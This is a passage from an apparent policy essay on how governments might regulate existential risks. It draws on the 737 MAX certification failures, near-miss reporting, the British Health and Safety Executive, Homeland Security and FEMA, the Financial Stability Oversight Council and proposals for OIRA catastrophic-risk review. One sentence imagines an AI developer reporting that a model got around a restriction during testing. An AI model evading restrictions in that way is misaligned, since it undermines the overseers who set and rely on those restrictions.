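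Some designees had trouble serving both the FAA and their employer. In a 2015 settlement over safety and quality problems, Boeing had to promise that the two most senior people in its designee programme would not advocate for the company. In an internal survey a year later, 39 per cent of the Boeing designees who responded reported perceiving "undue pressure".

According to World of Aviation, the FAA office that supervised Boeing's designees had just 47 employees, who also had to certify the company's aircraft. The Transportation Department's inspector general had already warned in *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015) that the FAA had no comprehensive way to determine how many people such oversight required.

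### What Boeing told the FAA about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was the twelfth variation on an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing was in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus model, and wanted 737 pilots to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. It applied for an amended type certificate, so only the parts it had changed, and any others those changes affected, had to be assessed against newer rules, with some exceptions.

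The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in certain conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A single faulty sensor could therefore set it off at the wrong moment, and the pilots would have to recognise the problem and cut power to the part of the tail it was moving.

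The House committee's investigators later pieced together what people at Boeing knew and how little of it reached the FAA.

| Date | Inside Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation, and calls the result "catastrophic" | Four designees knew about the test, but the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
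| June 2013 | Staff agree to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training | A designee agreed to the plan, and the investigators found no evidence that the FAA heard of it |
| 2015–16 | Designees ask whether one failed sensor could trigger MCAS, and whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly | The designee who raised the concerns about repeated activation did not pass them on |
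| March 2016 | Managers approve a redesign that lets MCAS move the tail further at low speed | Hours later the FAA lets Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, without knowing about the redesign |

Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will respond to such a problem within four seconds. Boeing did not have to tell the FAA about the slower response in the simulator, and the House committee accepts that the designees did not always break the rules when they stayed silent.

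By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87 per cent of the 737 Max's certification to Boeing, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the FAA depended on Boeing to point out significant changes, and that Boeing did not single out MCAS. The FAA was supposed to have its own engineers review the riskiest systems, but it relied partly on Boeing's descriptions to judge which systems were risky.

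### The crashes and the official findings

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

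Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond if the tail moved on its own. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 another faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

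The House committee blamed mistaken technical assumptions and concealment at Boeing, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by an FAA that the industry had captured. Democratic staff wrote its report, but the other reviews support much of the account. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently assess how Boeing proposed to certify it. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

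The inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. This is more troubling than a broken rule would have been, because officials could follow the process and still approve a dangerous aircraft. The investigators disagreed about how to change the process. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary asked many experts whether certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would have made it safer, and reported that they consistently said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this conclusion "utterly incorrect", because a new certificate would have required modern safety features that Boeing had left out, such as a system that helps pilots prioritise simultaneous warnings.

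Boeing's influence continued after the crashes. Senate Commerce Committee investigators found that the company had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

### Oversight since the 2020 reform

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot, and update that information when a design changes. The FAA must approve individual designees, give them advisers from its own staff, and examine the assumptions behind a new critical design feature before it delegates the work. Companies face penalties for interfering with designees.

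These reforms mostly concern designs, but the next serious failure was in manufacturing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight because Boeing's workers had not refitted four bolts. Nobody died. The FAA sent more inspectors and limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. The NTSB concluded in June 2025 that Boeing had failed to train and supervise its workers properly, and criticised the FAA for not dealing with the company's repeated problems. By October the FAA was satisfied enough to raise the limit to 42. It had also started to let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again, a task the FAA had taken back for the MAX in 2019.

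In June 2026, two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021 were still open. One was to update the rule on modified aircraft so that it deals properly with new technology in old designs, the problem that MCAS exposed. The FAA also still has trouble finding enough skilled people. Newsday reports that auditors who reviewed its oversight of United Airlines until December 2025 found staff shortages, and that some managers had told inspectors to work by video when they should have postponed the visit. Flying's *GAO Questions the FAA Office of Aviation Safety’s Workforce Oversight* reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA does not regularly reassess whether its engineers and inspectors have the skills they need.

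### Would more expertise have been enough?

The 737 MAX seems to show that a regulator with less expertise than the industry it oversees comes to depend on that industry. Some engineers in the FAA's Boeing office had limited experience of key technical parts of the aircraft. The FAA also had very few specialists in how people interact with machines, a subject that mattered in both crashes. Officials who do not understand a system cannot easily tell whether they can safely delegate its review, so they have to ask the company, which may have commercial reasons to make a new system sound like an old one.

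The FAA delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became safer, so some dependence on them is clearly tolerable. Some of Boeing's designees had the necessary expertise and asked the right questions about MCAS, but they had no duty to tell the FAA. The FAA's own specialists objected to a rudder cable design on the MAX and to lightning protection on the 787, but their managers sided with Boeing. More specialists would not have helped if managers were willing to overrule them. In a 2020 survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49 per cent of respondents believed that nobody would address safety concerns, and 34 per cent gave fear of retribution as a reason employees did not report them.

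Arvidsson's reliability review, which examines how people assessed a risk rather than the underlying science, would have raised some useful doubts about the MAX. The program's managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and in 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 working hours from testing the aircraft's electronics to save money. A reviewer without engineering training could have found this worrying. However, the House committee needed 18 months and an estimated 600,000 pages of records to compile its account. Tight deadlines and assessors on the company's payroll are also common in aircraft projects that turn out well. The review would have given officials a reason to look harder at the MAX, but probably also at most other new airliners.

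An agency for existential risk would find it harder to delegate safely than the FAA does. An aviation designee checks a design against detailed rules that regulators have developed over decades. A virology laboratory's safety officer has established containment standards, though they may not cover the effects of a newly altered virus. A designee at an AI company would have much less established guidance, and might have to decide both what counts as safe and whether the company had achieved it. Even the FAA slows down when its rules do not fit. GAO's *Electric Aircraft* (2026) reports that the FAA had not yet certified an electric aircraft for commercial operations and was evaluating designs case by case.

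The agency would also need enough in-house specialists in each hazard it covered to know which work it should never delegate. The FAA's 47 people were too few to oversee a single company in a mature industry.

### Can near misses replace accidents?

Aviation regulators have had a great deal of experience to learn from. GAO's *Federal Aviation Administration* (2025) puts American air traffic at over 45,000 flights a day, or more than 16 million a year, so a problem that arises once in a million flights would occur about 16 times a year. After a crash, investigators can usually recover the wreckage and the flight recorders, and the rest of the fleet can still be repaired. Regulators can't learn about extinction this way. The FAA grounded the MAX only after its second crash, but regulators would have to stop an extinction-level hazard before the first disaster.

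Near misses and smaller incidents can supply some of the missing experience. The confidential reports to NASA show that people will describe their mistakes before anyone dies if the law protects them. A laboratory could report a worker's infection or a failed filter, and an AI developer could report that a model had got around a restriction during testing.

Regulators don't always act on warnings. In 1972 a cargo door burst open on an American Airlines DC-10 over Ontario, but the crew managed to land. The NTSB recommended changes to the door, but the FAA accepted the manufacturer's assurance that it would arrange the repairs and did not issue a binding directive. Two years later the same kind of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and the crash killed 346 people.

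Better data has not solved this problem. After the 2025 collision over Washington, the NTSB searched records of earlier flights near the airport and found that airliners and helicopters had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of those cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA could have searched the same records before the collision.

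Near misses are also less informative about extinction than about air crashes. An analyst can compare thousands of close approaches with the occasional collision and estimate how often a close approach ends in one. No one can do the same for laboratory leaks and human extinction, so the last branches of an event tree would still be guesses.

The reports can still be useful. In June 2014, a government laboratory in Atlanta sent other laboratories anthrax samples that it had not properly killed. Dozens of workers may have been exposed, though none fell ill. That October, citing recent laboratory incidents, the United States government paused funding for certain experiments that might make influenza and some coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017, when it introduced a new review procedure. Officials could not learn from the anthrax incident how likely an altered influenza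 virus was to cause a pandemic, but they did not need to know that probability to pause the funding and write new rules.

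## Is one agency for all hazards better than one for each?

The nuclear and aviation regulators each oversee a single industry, yet the FAA has struggled to find enough people who understand aircraft. A dedicated agency for existential risk would need virologists, machine-learning researchers and experts in whatever hazard came next. A legislature could instead create a regulator for each hazard, but then no regulator would be responsible for comparing the hazards or looking for new ones. Governments have merged and split regulators many times for similar reasons. None of those regulators dealt mainly with extinction, but their history offers some evidence about which arrangement works better.

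### Breyer's central group

In 1993 Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who joined the Supreme Court a year later, published *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, a book about how American agencies regulate small health risks. He thought that officials with a narrow job often pursued it too far, which he called tunnel vision. In one case the Environmental Protection Agency tried to make a company spend another $9.3 million cleaning up a waste site in New Hampshire that had no children living nearby. The extra work would have made the soil safe for children to eat on 245 days a year instead of 70.

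Breyer also thought that publicity largely determined which risks agencies dealt with, and that their rules were inconsistent. Zubler (1994), in a review also called *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, repeats some of his figures. For each life saved, an FAA rule on cabin fires cost about $100,000 and an EPA rule on hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion. The EPA expected another rule, on sewage, to save one life every five years, but it would have led people to burn more waste, causing two deaths a year.

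Breyer proposed a small central group of civil servants who had worked in several agencies and could set priorities among them. The group would have a clear mission, authority across agencies, prestige and some protection from politics. According to Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, a newsletter critical of the plan, the group could have moved money out of the toxic-waste programme. Breyer modelled it on a White House office that already reviewed regulations, but he thought that office lacked the staff, scientific expertise and authority for the job.

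Joe Biden, then a senator, called Breyer presumptuous and elitist. Breyer answered that a central group would replace many separate decisions with a few policy choices and publish its criteria, so Congress and the public could see more easily what the government was doing. Williams, in another review called *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, thought Breyer had almost ignored interest groups, and doubted that even brilliant technocrats could overcome them. Zubler thought the group's remit was too wide, because Breyer wanted it to consider subjects as different as prenatal care and deforestation in Madagascar.

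Breyer was mainly worried about agencies spending too much on small risks, but a central group could equally well look for large risks on which agencies spend too little. Those large risks would be harder to compare. Officials can compare cabin fires with waste dumps because they have estimates of the lives saved. For engineered viruses and advanced AI, they would be comparing guesses, though they could still find out how much the government spends on each and whether anyone has a plan.

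Breyer's group would have left the FAA and the EPA to license aircraft and inspect waste sites with their own experts. His book therefore supports having one body compare hazards, but not having it regulate them all.

### Other advantages of a single agency

A single regulator could use the same procedures and reliability review for every hazard. It could also cover hazards that nobody has foreseen. If each department looks only for dangers in its own field, a new technology may belong to none of them, and an outside expert who is worried about it will not know whom to call. An agency with a general mandate would give that expert someone to call, but it couldn't hire specialists in a hazard it did not yet know about, so in the first months it might understand the new technology no better than any other department.

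Finally, with a single agency, Parliament or Congress would know whom to blame. When several bodies share responsibility for a danger, each can say it was waiting for another. This advantage depends partly on how the legislature organises itself, as the experience of the Department of Homeland Security showed.

### Why measurable goals crowd out others

A specialised regulator can recruit people who want to spend a career on one subject, and its staff all know what their job is. Its results may also be easier to judge. A biosafety office could count infected workers, failed filters and overdue inspections. An agency covering several hazards would have to combine these figures with measures of quite different things, and some of its work would produce no figures.

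In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), Biber, a law professor, treats an agency as an agent that carries out tasks for a principal, mainly Congress. Two tasks are complements if work on one makes the other easier, and substitutes if it makes the other harder. Congress rewards or punishes the agency based on the results it can observe, so if two tasks are substitutes and only one is easy to measure, the agency is likely to do too much of that one and too little of the other.

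This can happen even when officials are hardworking, honest and want exactly what Congress wants, because they must show results and can do so only for work that somebody can measure. Biber's main example is the United States Forest Service, which critics have long accused of putting timber production ahead of its other goals. Timber is easier to count than endangered species, many of which are rare, shy and hard to find. Biber thinks habit and the professional outlook of their staff often keep agencies from trying to invent better measures.

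Suppose an agency has money for ten more inspectors and must divide them between virology laboratories and AI developers. If it sends all ten to the laboratories, it can report more inspections and perhaps fewer infected workers the next year. If it sends them to the AI developers, they may reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but the agency will have little to report. After several such decisions, the laboratories would have most of the inspectors, even if everyone at the agency believed AI was more dangerous.

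Separate regulators would protect the AI inspectors from that competition, but a similar problem would remain within each field, because ordinary accidents are easier to count than catastrophes. A biosafety office might spend its time on needle injuries and neglect an experiment that could start a pandemic. Biber's argument therefore supports giving extreme risks to people who have no ordinary accidents to deal with, whether they work in one office or several.

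Biber thinks splitting an agency is often impractical, because its goals are too closely connected. He suggests using a second agency to watch the first. The second agency might only comment on decisions, in the hope of persuading or embarrassing the first, or it might have the power to block them. For example, federal agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service to make sure their projects do not drive an endangered species to extinction, and citizens can sue to enforce this. A power to block is more effective than a power to comment, but leads to more delay and litigation.

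### Carrigan's comparison of American agencies

Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, tested the related belief that regulators do badly when they also have other jobs. Critics had said this about the Federal Reserve after the financial crisis, the American offshore drilling regulator after the Gulf oil spill, and Japan's nuclear regulator after Fukushima. Carrigan pointed out that three memorable disasters don't prove a general pattern, and looked for one among 144 federal agencies.

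Carrigan's data came from a rating scheme that the White House budget office ran from 2002 to 2008. Examiners scored more than 1,000 government programmes, and he used the part of the score that measured whether a programme achieved its goals. He averaged these scores for each agency, giving more weight to larger programmes, and sorted the agencies by the kind of work they did.

| Type of agency | Number | Average score out of 100 |
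|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and has other programmes | 38 | 47.9 |

The mixed agencies scored about nine points lower than the other agencies as a group. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would appear by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. The gap remained about as large after Carrigan adjusted for each agency's funding and political leaning, and when he compared agencies within the same department.

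Critics usually say that a mixed agency neglects regulation in favour of its other work. Carrigan found no sign of this, because mixed agencies scored almost as badly on regulation (49 points) as on their other work (48). Their staff were slightly less likely to say they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, which explained only part of the gap.

The scores are a doubtful measure of safety because they record whether a programme met agreed goals, which an agency could do for years while missing the danger that mattered most. Examiners in a Republican White House also gave higher scores to agencies with a conservative reputation. Carrigan corrected for this, but political leaning, funding and the mixture of tasks together explained only about 11 per cent of the variation in scores. Weak agencies that Congress had already broken up were missing from the mixed group, so the true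 gap could be larger than he measured.

Carrigan's comparison is also less relevant to an agency for existential risk than it first seems, because he counted an agency as mixed if it regulated and also did something else, such as making grants. An agency that regulated viruses, AI and nuclear material and did nothing else would belong with the pure regulators, which scored best, although there were only 11 of them. It would become mixed if it also funded vaccine research or helped companies develop safer AI.

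A later study, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan 2018), found that agencies with more programmes did worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people. A legislature could avoid that conflict by assigning grant-making to a different body, but an agency for all hazards would still have more programmes than an agency for one.

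Carrigan also thinks separation has drawbacks. His formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) shows that one organisation can do better than two, despite the confusion about priorities, if the work behind its goals needs close coordination. Virology and AI need some coordination, because an AI model might help design a pathogen. But most of a laboratory inspector's work has no connection with AI, so two agencies could probably manage with a joint team for that problem.

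### Can overlapping agencies catch each other's mistakes?

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued that duplication in government is not always waste. Engineers put spare systems into aircraft because any part may fail, and a second agency can likewise catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose each of two regulators fails to notice one dangerous project in ten. If their mistakes are independent and either can stop a project, they will both miss only one in 100.

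This protection also stops more safe projects. If each regulator wrongly stops one safe project in ten, together they will stop 19 in 100. The second regulator may also catch far fewer dangers than calculated, because two regulators who read the same company's risk assessment are likely to miss the same flaw. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, has warned that people may take less care when they think somebody else is watching.

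Overlap can even make matters worse if applicants can choose their regulator. Before the financial crisis, American banks had some choice of regulator because they could change their type of charter. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007 and nearly collapsed within a year. The office also supervised the savings bank Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, and the parent company of the insurer AIG, which needed a government rescue. Congress abolished the office in 2010. A second agency for existential risk would therefore be useful only if applicants needed approval from both agencies and the second had its own sources of information.

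### What joined and left the Health and Safety Executive

Britain has tried something close to a single regulator for major industrial hazards. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens, a former head of the coal industry, reported that five government departments and seven inspectorates shared responsibility for safety at work. Parliament responded with a general law in 1974, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) brought most of the inspectorates together from 1975. Since then, governments have repeatedly added hazards to the HSE's remit and removed them.

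| Hazard | Joined the HSE | Left the HSE |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sites | 1975, in the original merger | 2014, to the independent Office for Nuclear Regulation |
| Railways | 1990, from the transport department | 2006, to the body that already regulated railway finances |
| Offshore oil and gas | 1991, after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people | Still there |
| High-rise buildings | From 2022, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people | 2026, to a separate Building Safety Regulator |

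The HSE's main method works for very different hazards. An operator must write a safety case, a document that identifies what could go catastrophically wrong and explains why the protections are adequate. Inspectors then challenge it. Operators of nuclear sites, oil platforms and large chemical plants must make this kind of argument, and since the Grenfell fire so must the people responsible for tall residential buildings. This requirement is much like Arvidsson's submission duty.

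The experts were harder to share. The nuclear inspectorate had trouble recruiting and keeping staff on civil service pay when private companies were planning new reactors and wanted the same people. One reason for creating the Office for Nuclear Regulation was to let it set its own pay and conditions. It also took over nuclear security and the transport of radioactive material, so nuclear companies had fewer regulators to deal with. The pay problem would be worse at an agency for existential risk. To hire the best machine-learning researchers, it might have to pay them several times as much as its virologists.

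The HSE had a similar shortage of specialists when it ran the building safety regulator. Developers in England cannot start work on a residential building of at least 18 metres or seven storeys until the regulator approves the design. The target for a new building was 12 weeks, but by 2025 many developers were waiting more than half a year. Each application needed a team of fire engineers, structural engineers and building inspectors. The HSE's long experience of safety cases had not given it enough of these specialists, so it had to bring most of them in from other organisations, which were also short of them. The government announced in 2025 that it would move the regulator out of the HSE, partly as a step towards a single regulator for construction, and did so in January 2026.

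The HSE's record was mixed. Britain had no nuclear disaster while the HSE regulated its reactors, and the nuclear inspectors left mainly for staffing reasons. Accidents killed 651 employees in 1974 and 124 workers in the year to March 2025, although the decline of mining and heavy industry accounts for some of the difference. The delays in building safety might have been as bad in a new agency, which would have needed the same scarce engineers. Complaints about nuclear regulation also continued after the inspectors left the HSE. In November 2025 a government taskforce found that nuclear developers still had to satisfy too many regulators, and recommended a single commission to lead those regulators.

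### Disaster management inside Homeland Security

The United States carried out a much larger merger after the attacks of 11 September 2001. President Bush hoped that putting more authority under one cabinet official would remove barriers to coordination, according to a FindLaw column. In 2003 the new Department of Homeland Security absorbed all or part of 22 agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates federal help after disasters.

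FEMA already practised all-hazards planning, which means preparing for the needs that many disasters have in common. People need warning, evacuation, shelter and medical care whether the cause is a flood, an earthquake or a bomb. The Government Accountability Office found in 2005 that 30 of the 36 abilities the Department of Homeland Security wanted local emergency services to have would help with both terrorist attacks and natural or accidental disasters. But the department had derived those abilities from 15 imagined disasters, 12 of which were terrorist attacks. Nearly three-quarters of its grants to emergency services that year came from programmes aimed explicitly at terrorism.

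Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf coast in August 2005, flooded most of New Orleans and killed more than 1,300 people. FEMA was slow to deliver supplies and buses, and its leaders did not understand how bad the situation was. The agency had lost experienced staff, money and responsibility for preparedness since the merger. In 2006 Congress kept FEMA inside the department but gave it back most of its preparedness work, protected it from further reorganisation by the secretary, and required its head to have experience managing emergencies.

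The merger was probably one cause among several. State and city officials also made serious mistakes, and the levees were badly built. FEMA had coped reasonably well with four hurricanes in Florida in 2004, after the merger, and badly with Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was independent. Critics at the time said it had put too much effort into preparing for nuclear war.

FEMA's priorities therefore followed politicians' fears, from nuclear war to natural disasters in the 1990s and to terrorism after 2001. Biber's theory does not fully explain the shift to terrorism. Under a simple version of the theory, hurricanes should have received more attention because they are more frequent and easier to measure than terrorist attacks. The political reward for preventing another attack apparently outweighed those differences. An agency for several existential risks would face the same pressure, and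 after a pandemic it might work mostly on pandemics even if its statute required it to cover other risks.

The merger that created the Department of Homeland Security also didn't give Congress one clear view of the work. The commission on the September 11 attacks complained in 2004 that the department's leaders had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees. Each committee had kept its old subject, even though a single department was now responsible for them all.

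All-hazards planning is also more useful for responding to disasters than for preventing them. Shelters and hospital beds help in many kinds of emergency, but preventing a laboratory leak has little in common with keeping a bridge standing in an earthquake. FEMA's experience supports sharing response work across hazards, but it offers little support for having the same people license dangerous projects in unrelated fields.

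### Breaking up the Minerals Management Service

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a spill of several million barrels of oil in the Gulf of Mexico. The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, regulated the safety of offshore drilling, leased the seabed to oil companies, and collected the government's share of the revenue. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said these three missions conflicted, and by October 2011 he had divided them among three new bodies.

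The diagnosis resembled the one that had led Congress to split the Atomic Energy Commission. Carrigan thinks it was only partly right. The revenue collectors, many of them in Colorado, worked largely apart from the staff who oversaw drilling, who were in Louisiana. The Interior Department had designed the agency that way in 1982 because earlier arrangements had neglected revenue collection. Leasing and safety staff did work closely together, which created more risk of a conflict between them. But Carrigan attributes the emphasis on drilling mainly to politicians and a public that wanted more domestic oil.

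If he is right, separate bodies might have yielded to the same pressure. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's review of his 2017 book describes a costly cycle in which governments merge agencies to improve coordination, split them to protect neglected goals, and may merge them again when coordination suffers. The Gulf has not had another spill on that scale since the break-up, but such spills were already rare, and the government also tightened its rules on wells.

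The Minerals Management Service dealt with one industry, so its history is not evidence against an agency that covers several hazards. At most, it adds to the case, familiar from nuclear power, against having one agency both regulate and promote an industry.

### A council above the specialists

After the financial crisis, Congress chose an arrangement closer to Breyer's. Bank, securities and insurance regulators had each watched the firms in their own industry, but nobody had been responsible for dangers to the financial system as a whole. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, made up mostly of the heads of the existing regulators and chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The act also created a research office to collect data for the council, while the regulators kept their staff and powers.

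The council can recommend that a regulator adopt stricter rules, and the regulator must either comply or explain in writing why it will not. The council started this procedure in 2012 by proposing recommendations for money market funds, which had suffered a run in 2008, after the Securities and Exchange Commission failed to agree on reforms. The commission adopted a version of the reforms in 2014. The pressure seems to have worked, but the reforms were not enough, and the Federal Reserve had to support the funds again in 2020.

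The council also has the stronger power to place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision, by a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary. It did so with four companies in 2013 and 2014. One of them, the insurer MetLife, sued and won in 2016, partly because the council had not assessed how likely the company was to get into serious financial trouble. By the end of 2018, the council had released the other three.

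The MetLife case is worrying for an existential risk agency. The council could have drawn on decades of data about insurance companies, and a judge still found its assessment of the danger inadequate. An agency that wanted to place an AI developer under stricter supervision would have much less evidence about the probability of disaster. Its statute would have to authorize it clearly to act without an estimate of that probability.

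Another weakness of a council of regulators is that its members protect their own territory. The head of an agency that has missed a danger may be slow to point it out in front of colleagues. Breyer's group of career civil servants would be freer to do so, though it would also know less about each field.

### Which arrangement do the cases support?

On balance, the cases favour specialised regulators with a small separate body above them that compares hazards, looks for gaps and can require the regulators to answer its questions. The virology laboratory and the AI developer would each send their risk assessments to a regulator that understood their work. The central body would receive copies, read the ones that involved extreme risks, and press a regulator that seemed too lenient. It could also take charge of a new hazard until the legislature decided who should regulate it. Regulators would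 not have to merge to share methods such as the safety case, because they can copy them from one another.

The evidence for this arrangement is not strong. Most of these reorganisations followed a disaster, when investigators were looking for faults and the agency's structure was an easy one to find. American politicians blamed the 2001 attacks on having too many agencies and the oil spill on having too few. Either structure might have seemed sensible if the disaster had not happened. Agencies that combine hazards without trouble attract few inquiries, so they are probably underrepresented among the well-known cases. The same is true of specialised regulators that miss a danger outside their field without anyone noticing.

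The effect of structure is also hard to isolate, because nobody can rerun these events with a different structure and governments usually changed the law, the leaders and the budget at the same time. Carrigan's statistics cover many more agencies, but they compare combinations of tasks rather than hazards. The HSE is the closest precedent for a regulator of several unrelated hazards. It lasted for decades, although two of the hazards it stopped regulating needed experts who were hard to find. Where such experts are easy to recruit, a legislature would have less reason to prefer separate regulators.

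## Could existing departments do the work under central direction?

A government could also leave each hazard with the department that already handles it and have a central office make the departments act. This would not require a new regulator, and the office could start work under existing law. The United States already has a White House office that checks agencies' rules, and Breyer modelled his group of civil servants on it. Two American legal papers proposed using the White House office against catastrophic risk, and Toby Ord drew up a similar scheme for Britain. Congress tried a weaker version in the 2022 law that also defined existential risk.

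### What the White House reviews

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) is part of the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office. Before publishing an important rule, an agency estimates the rule's costs and benefits and sends the draft to OIRA, whose staff can press for changes. In *Catastrophic Risk Review*, Livermore (2022) argued that this process works tolerably for car safety and air pollution but badly for catastrophes. OIRA reviews the rules that agencies propose, so it has no rule to review if an agency doesn't propose one.

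Agencies do not always regulate as much as they could, although some economists have claimed that they do. William Niskanen thought that agency heads try to expand their budgets and powers to gain pay and prestige. Livermore replies that their pay barely depends on the size of the budget, that expansion attracts hostile attention, and that some appointees want to shrink their own agencies. The law also makes inaction easier. To issue a rule, an agency must collect data, invite comments and defend the result in court. A judge can order an agency to take action it has unreasonably delayed, but the burden of proof is so heavy that Livermore calls this power nearly a dead letter.

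Livermore gives three reasons why agencies are especially likely to neglect catastrophes. Responsibility is often scattered, as it was in the Covid-19 pandemic, or belongs to nobody, as he thought was true of advanced AI and bioengineering in 2022. Most of the people at risk cannot vote because they live abroad or are not yet born. And people find it hard to think about small probabilities. If the chance of an asteroid strike is one in a million each year, it is one in 100,000 over a decade but about 5 per cent over 50,000 years. He admits that people also overestimate dangers they dread or have seen in films.

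### A Catastrophic Risk Review, applied to supervolcanoes

Livermore wants OIRA to lead a government-wide review of catastrophic risks, and he drafted a presidential order to start it. A supervolcanic eruption is a good test case. It could damage the environment and food supply far beyond the surrounding area, and RAND estimates that one occurs about every 15,000 years. The example below applies Livermore's steps to such an eruption, with invented details.

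OIRA would first convene a working group, and each agency would send it a plan for finding and examining the catastrophic risks within its mandate. The Geological Survey could describe its monitoring of volcanoes, and FEMA its evacuation plans. The working group might find that the Agriculture Department has plans for one bad harvest but not for several in a row, a gap that no single agency had a reason to look for.

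The public would comment next. Volcanologists could point out which volcanoes have too few instruments, and food scientists could suggest crops that grow in colder weather.

The group would then compare the possible measures by their costs and benefits. Suppose an eruption would cost the country $10 trillion. At one eruption every 15,000 years, the expected loss is about $667 million a year. A programme of monitoring and food planning that cost $20 million a year would be worthwhile if it reduced the damage by more than 3 per cent. Geologists can estimate how often eruptions happen, but somebody would have to guess how much the programme would reduce the damage.

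The group would publish recommendations within 300 days of the president's order. It could ask the Geological Survey to install more instruments, Congress to pay for a food reserve, and the National Science Foundation to fund research on crops. Livermore expects a large effort at the start to clear a backlog of neglected risks, followed by regular updates.

The draft order is loosely worded. An agency must submit its plan "consistent with law and its resources and regulatory priorities", so an agency that had never made volcanoes a priority could simply say so in its plan. Livermore copied that phrase from a 2011 order by President Obama, which gave agencies 120 days to submit their plans, but his draft sets a date only for the final recommendations. He also defines catastrophic risks as those that threaten "the continued viability of the national community", although elsewhere he criticises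 governments for ignoring harm to people abroad.

OIRA has some experience prompting agencies to act. Under President George W. Bush, it sent about a dozen public "prompt letters" asking agencies to consider particular actions. One encouraged the Food and Drug Administration to require trans fat labels, which it did. Under Obama's order, agencies searched their old rules for ones to change or repeal and came up with several hundred initiatives projected to save billions of dollars. Livermore calls these useful successes but does not claim they were the best use of agencies' time.

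They are also fairly weak precedents. The Food and Drug Administration already had the power to require trans-fat labels, and the search for old rules was mostly expected to save money. A review of catastrophic risks would mean spending agencies' money on dangers that might not materialise for centuries. Livermore warns that OIRA is already short of staff and that Congress would have to pay for more.

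### Guidance, principles and annual reports

In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) made three related proposals to the federal government. He focused on disasters that could kill at least tens of millions of people, and he grouped extinction with them because most of the same policies apply.

His first proposal was to amend Circular A-4, the guidance for agencies on analysing the costs and benefits of their rules. Agencies would estimate a rule's effects on catastrophic risk in numbers where they could, and also make a case in words, because a tiny and uncertain probability of an enormous loss can dominate the calculation. The amendment would cover rules meant to prevent a catastrophe and rules with other purposes that might make one more likely.

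Circular A-4 covers only formal rules, and much of what the government does about catastrophic risk involves no rule. For example, it funds research on dangerous pathogens and decides how to store nuclear weapons safely. Phillips-Robins therefore added a set of nonbinding principles under which all departments would keep a register of relevant risks, look for ways to reduce them, and stop dismissing a risk merely because its probability fell below an arbitrary threshold.

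To give the scheme some force, he proposed an executive order that would require every agency with relevant risks to send OIRA an annual plan. The plan would include experts' estimates of how likely and how severe each catastrophe would be, explain the uncertainties, and propose action by the agency, the wider government or Congress. Public reports might attract attention from legislators and the press.

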